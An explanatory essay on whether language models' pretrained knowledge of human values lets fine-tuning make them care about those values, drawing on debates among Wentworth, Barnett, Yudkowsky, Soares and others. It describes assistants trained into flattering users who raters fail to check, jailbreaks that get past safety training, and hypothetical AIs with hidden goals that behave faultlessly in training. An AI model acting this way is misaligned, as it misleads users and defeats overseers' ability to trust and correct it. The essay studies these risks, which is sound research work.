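# Whether a language model's pretrained knowledge of human values lets fine-tuning aim it at them

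## The claim, the objection, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these programs into assistants by training them in stages. In the first and largest stage, a model learns from more writing than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, much of it about what people want, admire, resent and forbid. Developers then train it to behave well, using far less data. Some researchers infer that this later training is easy, because the model already has a concept of human values and training need only connect its behaviour to that concept. Others reply that a model can predict what people value without those values guiding what it does. They think the later training may connect the model's behaviour to something that only resembles human values, such as whatever its judges approve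 of.

"Human values" in the ordinary sense are the judgements people give when asked what is good or bad. In the idealised sense, they are what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Without a qualifier, the phrase has the ordinary sense.

### How developers build an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code, without labels for what is true or good. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable.

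In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why learning to continue text teaches a model so much. Continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires a way to multiply, and continuing a story requires some grasp of what the characters believe and want. In their example, a model completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. David can either help a friend or protect his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

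A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It has no settled character and will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a doctor's. A user can still get it to act as an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

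Developers want something more dependable, so they fine-tune. Fine-tuning is any later training that changes how the pretrained model behaves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version, which supplied the basic pattern. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests, then trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning.

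Next the contractors compared several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings: a separate network that reads an answer and gives it a score, r. In the usual formulation, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

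Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of about 1.4 points means that four raters in five would pick A.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more probable when it earns a high score. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to favour high-scoring answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that the algorithm also limits the size of each update, because unlimited updates would ruin the model's ability to use language.

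Raters preferred the answers of the fine-tuned model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

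Developers have since varied this pattern. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. Often a second language model judges the outputs instead of people. Some teams add a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on documents chosen to teach it something, such as what its values are meant to be. "Preference training" covers any fine-tuning on judgements of which outputs are better, whoever or whatever makes them.

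Few developers publish enough to show how the stages compare in size, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The chat version of the model was then trained on 2,152,112 prompts in supervised fine-tuning and 259,922 in preference training. Those counts leave out some examples, because the chat version starts from a sibling model that had already been fine-tuned, and prompts can't be compared directly with tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives both sizes in tokens, with 5.93 trillion for Olmo 3's pretraining and 45 billion for all its fine-tuning stages, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model trained on another 150 to 200 billion tokens of midtraining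 and practice on long documents. Olmo 3 therefore had the opportunity to learn nearly everything it knows about people before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

### The optimistic argument in four premises

John Wentworth made an early and unusually explicit version of the argument in *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong. Later versions were more confident. In *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?*, from November 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote that models learn good and bad in pretraining and that a little training then pushes them into "the good attractor", a region of behaviour they tend to return to. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning succeeds because it selects from "a normative prior already generated by pre-training", meaning a stock of human norms that the model absorbed from text.

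These authors differ in emphasis, but the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Pretraining gives the model a concept of human values, meaning something it represents internally and can use to sort new cases.
2. The model represents that concept in a way that later training can pick out cheaply.
3. Preference training connects the model's behaviour to that concept, and not to a proxy that fits the same data.
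4. The connection holds in new situations, under more training and at greater capability.

Wentworth offers a thought experiment that separates knowing human values from pointing a model at them, which means making a concept the model already has guide its choices. A physical simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they would ever do or say about right and wrong, so in one sense it would contain their values. Yet nobody could use it to aim a machine at those values, because nothing in it marks out which arrangement of molecules amounts to a value. A neural network may be easier to aim than the simulation. Wentworth observes that trained networks often represent a complicated thing like a tree simply, as a single direction in their internal activity, and he suspects that human values are a similarly "natural" abstraction, one that many different learners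 would arrive at.

"Cheaply" can also be defined exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how hard it is to adapt a model to a task by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's parameters. No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so they can only give upper limits on its length, but these limits are low. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, brought the larger Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems, where none of their base models had scored above 29.6% unaided. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results make premise 2 plausible for skills but leave open whether values behave like skills.

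The remaining premises concern the training itself. Here a proxy is something that matches human values on the training data but differs from them elsewhere. Wentworth assumes that any data about what people want is at best a proxy for what they value. He hopes that a model with a simple representation of values can use it more easily than it can learn how the data came about. He put the chance that prediction alone produces a simple representation of human values at about 70%. If it does, he put the chance that later training leads the model to use it at only 10 to 20%. He estimated that the whole path had about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. So Wentworth doubted premise 3 from the start, though he thought the argument worth making.

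Premise 4 requires more than good behaviour in ordinary conversations. Garriga-Alonso's answer is that each aligned model helps to supervise and train its successor, so no single generation has to make a large jump. Simon, his opponent in the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, replied that there may be only one attempt at the generation that matters, and that current methods are too weak to scale that far.

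### The objection

The usual objection is that a model can know what people value and not care. Here, a model cares about a value if the value guides its choice of actions, whether or not the model has feelings. Being able to predict or describe the value is not enough. The base model that wrote David's story can follow the reasoning of both a loyal friend and a disloyal one, but neither kind of reasoning governs what the model does in general. The distinction became prominent when Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's grasp of ordinary morality should count as good news about alignment, and his critics answered that they had never expected understanding to be the hard part.

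People who press this objection can therefore accept premise 1. A machine capable enough to be dangerous would have to understand people well, so that understanding is not reassuring. They can also accept premise 2, because a model that represents honesty in a simple form probably represents flattery in a simple form too, in which case neither is easier for training to target. They dispute the step from these premises to premise 3, that training attaches behaviour to the values and not to a proxy, and to premise 4, that the attachment lasts.

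They can cite an early warning against premise 3. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that models trained with human raters "are incentivized to exploit" quirks of the labelling process. Ettinger and colleagues ran into a mild case with Olmo 3. Most of their preference pairs set an answer from a large model against one from a much smaller model, and a GPT model judged others. In both sets the preferred answers tended to be longer, so models trained on them unintentionally learned to write longer replies as well as better ones. The team had to filter the conversational pairs, keeping only those whose two answers differed by no more than 100 tokens.

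*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay from February 2026, applies the same reasoning to safety training. A model refuses a plainly harmful request in its familiar form, then complies when someone rewords it in a way unlike the training examples. The essay argues that the model understood the rule against helping people do harm, but that training taught it narrower habits that happened to produce refusals. Some commenters disagreed, saying that a model that falls for a trick may have good values and poor judgement.

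The objection to premise 4 concerns a future AI far more capable than people, with far more options open to it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way" to leave them anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with the full set of human values at a low weight might eventually get round to human flourishing, but one with only some humanlike fragments of those values might satisfy them in ways that leave no place for people, even if it had been pleasant as a chatbot.

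### A weak business plan

Suppose a user shows an assistant her plan for a café and asks whether it is sound. It is not, because the rent alone would take most of the income she predicts. The assistant could tell her so, or it could praise the concept and wish her luck. Raters compare pairs of answers like these for many plans, and they choose the honest answer about 80% of the time. In the other 20% they choose the flattering one, perhaps because they skimmed the figures or because the honest answer sounded harsh. Developers then train the assistant on these comparisons.

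An optimist expects the assistant to learn honesty, because pretraining has already given it a concept of frank, useful advice, drawn from many exchanges in which a friend or bank manager had to deliver bad news. That concept explains most of the raters' comparisons, and the exceptions look like noise. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the link between this concept and the assistant's answers, so the assistant would be equally frank with a patient who asks about a worthless remedy and with a founder whose plan has a flaw that no rater would have found.

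An objector points out that pretraining has also given the model a good idea of what pleases a reader. "Give the answer this rater will approve of" fits the 80 honest choices just as well, and it may fit the other 20 better if they follow a pattern. Suppose most of those 20 involve users who mention that they have put their savings into the business. A reward model can learn this pattern and score flattery higher for those users, and reinforcement learning will then make flattery more probable for the people it could hurt most. The resulting assistant is honest about problems that raters notice, such as the rent, but encouraging about plans with flaws that raters miss. As models come to understand business better than their raters do, more plans will have flaws that the model can find and the raters can't.

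The two assistants would give the same advice on most of the plans in the training data. Asking them about honesty would not distinguish them either, because both learned from pretraining what a good adviser should tell a hopeful founder, and both could explain it correctly.

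## Knowing human values, writing them down, and caring about them

The example of the two café assistants separates knowing what people value from caring about it. Much of the argument about language models concerns a third problem between these two, which is getting the knowledge out in a usable form, as an explicit function that scores how good any outcome is by human standards.

A toy decision-maker keeps the three apart. Suppose a machine considers each action a open to it, predicts how probable each outcome o would be, and takes the action with the largest value of

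Σ P(o given a) × U(o), summed over every outcome o

P is the machine's prediction and U is the score. Suppose a robot's owner wants tea. The short route through the hall gives a 99% chance of tea within a minute but is certain to smash her vase, while the long route leaves the vase intact and gives a 95% chance. If U awards one point for tea and nothing else matters to the score, the robot takes the short route, which scores 0.99 against 0.95, even if P includes a perfect forecast of how upset she will be. If U also deducts half a point for a broken vase, the short route's score drops to 0.49 and the robot takes the long route.

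Understanding people means getting P right. Scoring means finding a U that matches human judgement. Caring means that the machine chooses by that U rather than another function. Even a flawless U would not protect the vase if it sat unused in a file on the owner's computer.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, called the scoring problem "value identification" or "value specification". Others later used "outer alignment" for much the same thing, and "inner alignment" for getting a machine to pursue the goal its designers chose. Understanding corresponds to premise 1 of the optimistic argument, and caring to premises 3 and 4. Scoring is close to premise 2, but premise 2 concerns how a model stores its concept of human values, whereas scoring only requires that people can get reliable verdicts from the model.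 A model could in principle give excellent verdicts from a tangled representation that training couldn't easily pick out.

### The wish, the broom and the genie

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a device with no understanding at all. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user assigns each outcome o a probability of reset, r(o). Only futures without a reset happen, so the pump in effect multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by 1 − r(o) and rescales. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1.

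A man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his elderly mother inside. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so he holds up her photograph for its scanners and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump avoids any future in which the user presses its Emergency Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it. If he had ruled out explosions, she would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

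Each condition added to the wish rules out one bad outcome and leaves countless others possible. The son wants his mother alive, unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with her family. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person, though he might hesitate if that person were a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The shortest message that captured all of a person's judgements would be finite but long. Computer scientists call the length of that message the algorithmic complexity of the thing it describes.

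The pump acts only on the score it receives and understands nothing, so in the toy model the result depends entirely on U. Many readers have therefore taken the essay as a claim about how hard scoring would be for AI. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note rejecting one version of that reading. He wrote that he never meant that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. The complexity matters because designers must get an AI to want something that complex.

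In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then at MIRI, used the example of the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He then separated the objective from the process that selects actions, and said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good way for machines to learn values and in correctly connecting the action-selecting process to the resulting objective. He was therefore concerned both with getting the objective right and with making the machine care about it. A defender of MIRI later explained that the example was meant to show how hard it is to turn even a small task into a ranking of outcomes that a powerful machine could safely maximize, not that a machine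 might misunderstand the word "fill".

The most quoted phrase in this debate is the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines a seed AI, a starting program that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Its programmers write its utility function, the U of the toy model, while their own grasp of human value is poor. The machine later understands human values perfectly, but it is already pursuing the function they wrote, and its new understanding gives it no reason to change. The programmers can't solve this by telling the seed to adopt real human values once it is clever enough to know them, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, before the seed could understand what they mean by it.

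Readers disagree about what the title means. People usually quote it as a summary of the caring problem, in which a machine knows what people want but has no motive to provide it. Matthew Barnett, whose argument comes next, points out that Bensinger's genie cares intensely about the function it has and is indifferent only to what the programmers meant by it. One commenter replied that, if so, the title is misleading and the essay tells us little about language models, because nobody hand-codes a utility function for them. On Barnett's reading, a better function would have been enough to save the programmers, while on the usual reading they would also have had to make the machine adopt it. Bensinger's text gives some support to each reading, since the trouble begins as a mistake in writing the function and persists because the machine's later understanding doesn't change its goals.

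MIRI's formal papers also contain both concerns. Its 2017 technical agenda accepts that a system might work out what its designers intended, but concludes that designers must also build the system to pursue those goals. It compares the system to people, who can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. A few lines later, it calls writing out human intentions in machine-readable form implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. In the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a formal specification could fit human intentions poorly, which is a concern about writing values down. When he defended his record in 2023, he quoted a sentence about caring from the same abstract, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

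### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Barnett begins *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) by agreeing that MIRI's researchers never expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values, and that they always saw making an AI care about those values as an additional difficulty. His critics often missed these concessions.

Barnett infers that MIRI expected difficulty both in obtaining an explicit function that scores outcomes with the fidelity of an average person's judgement and in getting an AI to maximise it. He quotes a fable from Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on why alignment is hard, in which programmers give an AI the wrong utility function. He quotes Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and the passages on the broom and cauldron. Yudkowsky had also listed the complexity of human value among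 the reasons to expect large extra difficulty in building a friendly AI.

He then explains why scoring requires more than understanding. An AI that merely understands people might lie about what it knows or stay silent. A solution to scoring is a function that people can consult and could in principle connect to a separate system that maximises it.

Barnett thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was well on the way to supplying a value function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users intended rather than what they literally typed. He expected that people would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the reply as an "adequate" value function, meaning one about as good as a human's. He didn't think GPT-4 had fully achieved this, but the cauldron task no longer looked to him like one on which near-future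 systems would fail dramatically.

A critic could object that a safe function has to be far better than human. Barnett thinks this raises the standard after the fact. The wishes essay is about capturing the judgements the son himself would make, which are already in his brain and are human values in the ordinary sense. Barnett sees Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on human values in the idealised sense as an aspiration, not the minimum for survival. He cites Yudkowsky's statement that "difficult" refers to getting an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone, not one with perfect values.

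Barnett concludes that MIRI's researchers should think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to think. When one critic seemed to read him as saying that alignment is easy, he replied that he had avoided saying so, partly because inner alignment remained unsolved and looked like the hard part. He thought a full solution would probably require understanding neural networks' internal workings far better than anyone then did.

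### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He considered getting human values into an AI's preferences a separate task from getting them into its predictive model. Better prediction does help, in his view, because an AI must have knowledge of human values before it can care about them. He compared this progress to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but is no more likely to work because they have improved.

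In his account, complexity makes the transfer harder. An unreliable method might be good enough to get a single bit of information into an AI's preferences, but human values contain far more than one bit, so the same method has many more chances to go wrong. As a hypothetical example, a method that transfers each element correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of a hundred elements right about 37% of the time.

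An optimist will object that the hundred elements may not be independent. If a model already has a single concept that holds them together, fine-tuning only needs to point at that concept to transfer them all. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle how much information that pointing takes, but it does show that a correct answer about values is no evidence that any transfer has taken place.

A reply on MIRI's side of the thread argued that preferences are harder to get right than predictions because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. Poor reasoning about biology usually goes with poor reasoning elsewhere, so any training that rewards accuracy will tend to correct it. But a machine that is indifferent to human welfare can predict stars and markets as well as one that isn't. Suppose designers want an AI to fill the universe with diamond, and it ends up wanting to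 calculate digits of pi. If it also believes that making diamonds will serve its real goal, it performs just as well in training, so training doesn't select against that goal. Partial competence also tends to lead to more competence, whereas having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half.

The commenter 1a3orn answered that reality, from a model's point of view, is whatever the training penalises. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalises wrong preferences just as it penalises false beliefs. Another reply added that a model that had learned never to lie would be penalised on the exceptions until it learned them too. These arguments seem right for conduct that trainers can recognise and grade, but they don't apply to the pi-calculator, because its conduct in training is faultless.

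Barnett thought Yudkowsky had answered a stock argument rather than his own. He had never claimed that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, and he wanted to discuss how outcomes are scored. They returned to the question in 2024 under the wishes essay, in comments collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*. Yudkowsky granted that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment. He thought those approaches would still be too hard, because nobody knows how to aim an AI at anything, and the box would not reduce the complexity of what has to go inside the AI. Barnett replied that his point about outer alignment could hold without a theory of the whole problem. Yudkowsky rejected the division of alignment into outer and inner, and gave the usefulness of such a box as an example of a question that doesn't fit it.

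Barnett argued that judging an output is generally easier than producing it, and that supervisors can use tools that have no goals of their own. He therefore expected supervisors to assess each system's work accurately and people to keep control as they trained more capable systems. If so, scoring would help make systems care about human values. But this depends on the evaluator continuing to catch attempts to fool it, and Barnett acknowledged that he was more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky.

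### Phoning a stranger

A commenter summarized Yudkowsky's and Barnett's positions. In this summary, Yudkowsky argues that human values are a small target, so an AI won't come to care about them by luck. Barnett argues that a very short message now points to roughly human values, because a programmer can write code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is a short instruction too. In his view, nobody thinks the telephone makes alignment much easier, and phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't either. If GPT-4 is major good news, he argued, someone has to explain how to use it to solve part of the problem.

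The objection is strong because the stranger meets Barnett's own standard. Barnett counts a value function as adequate if it judges about as well as a human. People could already consult eight billion humans, so the mere existence of such a judge can't be what changed.

One commenter called the analogy bad because the stranger would know little about the decision, would be too slow to consult every time, and would be less intelligent than the machine asking. An AI built from a language model would have the understanding inside it, more like a person plugged into your brain who shares your train of thought. This answers the objections about speed and context. But it changes the claim from one about a function that people can consult to one about a machine steered by its own understanding of values, and whether training produces such a machine was the question at issue.

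A less ambitious answer is that a model's knowledge of human values makes it useful for scoring training data. Bensinger asked Barnett whether he had some additional benefit in mind, such as producing enormous numbers of new moral judgements without hiring thousands of people, and developers now get that benefit. Olmo 3's developers had a GPT model judge some of its preference pairs, a job for which random phone calls would have been useless. Bensinger's objection doesn't apply to this use, but it does refute the idea that having a short instruction for finding human values is most of the work of building a machine that follows them. The new model might take on the judge's values, or it might instead learn what the judge rewards.

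### Whether human-level judgement is enough

Soares had a different objection, to the function itself. GPT-4 knows to call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But Soares thought the hard part of specifying values was singling out concepts that remain good to aim at when a very powerful machine pursues them, and he didn't think that answering dilemmas as well as a person does would achieve this. He wasn't asking for a superhuman ethicist. In his view, people's thumbs-up or thumbs-down judgments on a set of dilemmas contain too little information about what makes a future worth having.

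Barnett thought this underestimated GPT-4, which could discuss moral subtleties far beyond flat tyres. He argued that if ordinary people can pick out the right concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too, and he asked Soares to name something people could do that models still couldn't do by 2028.

Soares denied that people can write down human values directly in a form suitable for connecting to a superintelligence. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process such as "find out what humanity would want on reflection" and leaving the content to be discovered. He predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with such an indirect scheme. He also warned against replacing the careful people with a language model's picture of them, because small flaws in how the modeled people reflect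 could compound into very different ends.

How good the function has to be depends on the range of options it will be used to search. When a person asks a model to rank five ordinary plans, human-level judgement is usually good enough. The Outcome Pump searches every possible future for the one with the highest score, so it will find whatever the function gets wrong. Barnett's standard fits the first case and Soares's fits the second, and the disagreement is partly about which case advanced AI will resemble.

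Even so, when Soares tried to restate Barnett's argument, he put "picking something worth optimizing for" at under 20% of the alignment problem. He added that learning values isn't all that hard if indirect specification is allowed to work. So if Barnett were entirely right about GPT-4, Soares would have reason to be more hopeful about less than a fifth of the problem.

### What they concede, and what is left

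Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen AI reaching the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their views. In another reply, someone on MIRI's side admitted that its researchers should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. Soares accepted that one possible argument for pessimism, that an AI with little exposure to people would find humanity wholly foreign, doesn't apply to language models.

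A year later, Barnett said that he had written carelessly and made himself easy to misread. He kept his view but restated it. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected an AI to pursue the goal its designers gave it so literally that it would cause disaster, like a machine told to make paperclips that wrecks the world to make more. He argued that language models instead usually do what the user meant. This claim is about how models behave, so it goes beyond scoring and is harder to dismiss as mere understanding. He was careful to say that it covers only current models.

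Neither side of the historical dispute is clearly right, because MIRI's texts treat writing down human values as a serious problem and also say that a machine could know those values and ignore them. One reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* thought that the whole field had changed its mind and then forgotten doing so. The reviewer said that in 2007 people thought it was impossible to safely extract approximate human values into a convenient format, because only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill everyone first, but that by 2023 a language model could do it. Another reviewer, Seth Herd, called the essay extremely important but badly executed, and thought that the discussion had not made progress on why some researchers find alignment so much harder than others do.

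The larger disagreement is over whether prediction and preference are separate in a language model. The toy model keeps P and U in different places, but a neural network has no parts labelled that way. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Stephen McAleese said that he saw no clear distinction between the two, and pointed out that developers build a reward model by taking a language model and adding an output that gives a score. The reward model can therefore draw on everything the language model knows, but that doesn't settle which part of the knowledge the score will depend on. A reward model that learned to favour flattery for founders who had staked their savings would also be drawing on the language model's knowledge about people.

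Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not hold them, and what evidence would distinguish the two. People who insist on the distinction should answer that question, as should people who think good conduct has already settled the matter.

A commenter called VojtaKovarik, who had always held that the problem was never about prediction, took a middle position. He wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences and the limits their developers set, but that the difficulty is getting powerful AIs to care robustly. In his view, a robustly caring model must not also care about other things, such as predicting accurately. Its values must carry over correctly to new situations, so that it doesn't end up maximising approval. They must also survive much stronger optimisation, for instance when someone builds the model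 into a long-running agent. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could make a model that resisted jailbreaks without separate input or output filters.

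## What it means for a pretrained model to have a concept of human values

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about what follows from a language model's knowledge of human values, but neither doubted that it has this knowledge. However, a model can predict what people value without having the kind of concept that premise 1 requires, or without storing that concept in the easily targeted form that premise 2 requires.

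One question in a standard test of moral judgement is whether it was clearly wrong to feed the neighbour's dog expired meat. A model that answers yes has predicted what most people would say, perhaps only because "expired" and "neighbour's dog" often appear in stories where someone misbehaves. A model might also represent wrongness internally in a simple way, so that someone could determine the verdict by inspecting its internal activity. And it might apply the concept correctly to unfamiliar cases, such as whether a daughter may delete a chatbot that her late father trained on his own letters.

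A model could predict human moral verdicts well without representing values simply, for example by storing a table of a billion verdicts. A simple representation can also give unreasonable verdicts on new cases. A model that stored wrongness as "somebody gets hurt" would classify surgery as wrong and painless theft as acceptable.

### Trees and values

Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation of a group of people contains their values but doesn't show where those values are represented. Trees would be just as hard to find in a similar simulation of a forest. Yet trained networks form simple representations of trees across many network designs and datasets, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees themselves rather than in any particular network.

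He calls "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. A tree's height can matter to someone across a field, but noise in the air wipes out any signal about the exact positions of the molecules in its bark. A network or a brain with limited computing power does well to keep the summary and drop the rest, so both end up with something like the concept "tree".

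In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they come from information that stays relevant at a distance. He had theorems only for the third claim. One of them, the telephone theorem, shows that in worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours, information matters over a long distance only if almost none of it is lost along the way. Wentworth said his mathematics did not yet address which minds would converge.

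He also gave an argument that bears on premise 2. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte pictures into apples and non-apples that a learner with no initial preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. A baby needs only one or two, so it must have a short list of candidate concepts before anyone says "apple". If pretraining gives a language model a similar short list, and what people value is on it, a modest amount of later training could be enough to pick it out. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* thought this could be made rigorous. Labels for what people value are scarce and ordinary observations are plentiful, but a learner needs few labels if they are simple to describe in terms it has already learned from the observations. The reviewer added that the learner still needs some labels, and that these can mislead it in the usual ways.

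It is less clear whether values resemble trees in this respect, because they look like a heap of rules of thumb that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce. Wentworth answered that a tree's biology is also messy, and that "tree" summarises it anyway. He treated values as a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He based his estimate of about 70% partly on how often crude systems had learned natural abstractions in practice.

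He later wrote that practically everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people and not about quantum fields. He was much less confident that the values themselves are, because they differ between cultures far more than opinions about what counts as a tree. The confusion is understandable, since the essay attaches the 70% to human values and not to their inputs.

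The distinction weakens the argument a good deal. In the toy decision-maker that chose a route to the tea, shared abstractions would supply the things that the score U refers to, such as vases and upset owners, but not the number of points U gives each one. A model could likewise have excellent concepts of savings, bankruptcy and hurt feelings without having settled how frank it should be with a hopeful café owner.

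Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the essay, accepted that abstractions can be more or less natural. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but they hardly ever would. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets, you will think of power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. Wentworth hopes that a few labelled examples would single out human values in the same way.

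Byrnes thought the answer depended on what "human values" means. For the idealised sense, he doubted that examples would help, because he could look at ten instances and not know what they were instances of. For the ordinary sense, he thought the natural abstraction hypothesis wasn't needed, because a system that learns from human language will have read people using the phrase and built concepts to match.

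For language models, this is a better argument for premise 1 than Wentworth's, since it relies only on what is in the training text. But it supports a less attractive concept. Byrnes called human values, as people use the term, "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". He expected that a machine maximising "human values" in the average YouTube video's sense of the phrase would produce showy displays of virtue and loyalty to the in-group, with little improvement to the world. Wentworth replied that he shared these doubts about values themselves.

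### Drawing moral judgements out of base models

If pretraining supplies the ordinary concept, a base model should be able to sort right from wrong before anyone trains it to. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested this on four base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Base models often answer direct questions badly, so the team used internal coherence maximisation, which gets a model to label a whole set of questions with no human answers to learn from.

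The method looks for the set of labels that best hangs together from the model's own point of view. It scores a candidate set by

Σ log P(label of item i, given item i and all the other labelled items) − a penalty for contradictions

with the sum running over every item. A set scores highly if the model finds each label easy to guess from the rest. The algorithm begins with a few items labelled at random, proposes labels for others and repairs contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

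One test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday conduct, with claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". When asked directly, the smaller Llama base model did barely better than guessing, and the largest got about 75% right. The Llama models' fine-tuned chat versions scored about eight points higher than their base versions. With the coherence method, all four base models agreed with the human judgements at least 81% of the time. They did better than the chat versions, even when the chat versions' prompts included many solved examples.

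A second test used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. On commonsense morality, the method raised the smaller Llama base model's score from 65% to 86% and that of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model from 67% to 96%. It did much worse on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, raising the smaller Llama only from 52% to 60% and the largest from 76% to 82%.

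These results show that the base models could tell people's moral verdicts apart, although direct questions had not revealed this. For ordinary cases, the results are good evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining. The models' accuracy may be somewhat inflated, though. ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators disagreed, so the remaining questions are easier. Both benchmarks also use material that was public before the models were trained, so the models may have seen some of the questions along with their answers.

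The prompts stated the moral question, for example by adding "Claim: What I did was clearly wrong" and leaving the model to finish with true or false, so the models didn't find morality on their own. The method can only bring out a concept that the prompt and the data already make prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method, includes a case designed to fail, in which the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mentioned the sun and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. So success on moral questions means that right and wrong are prominent for these models in a way that an arbitrary preference isn't, which is part of what premise 2 needs. It doesn't show that the models represent right and wrong in a simple way,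 because the method uses the whole network to produce each label.

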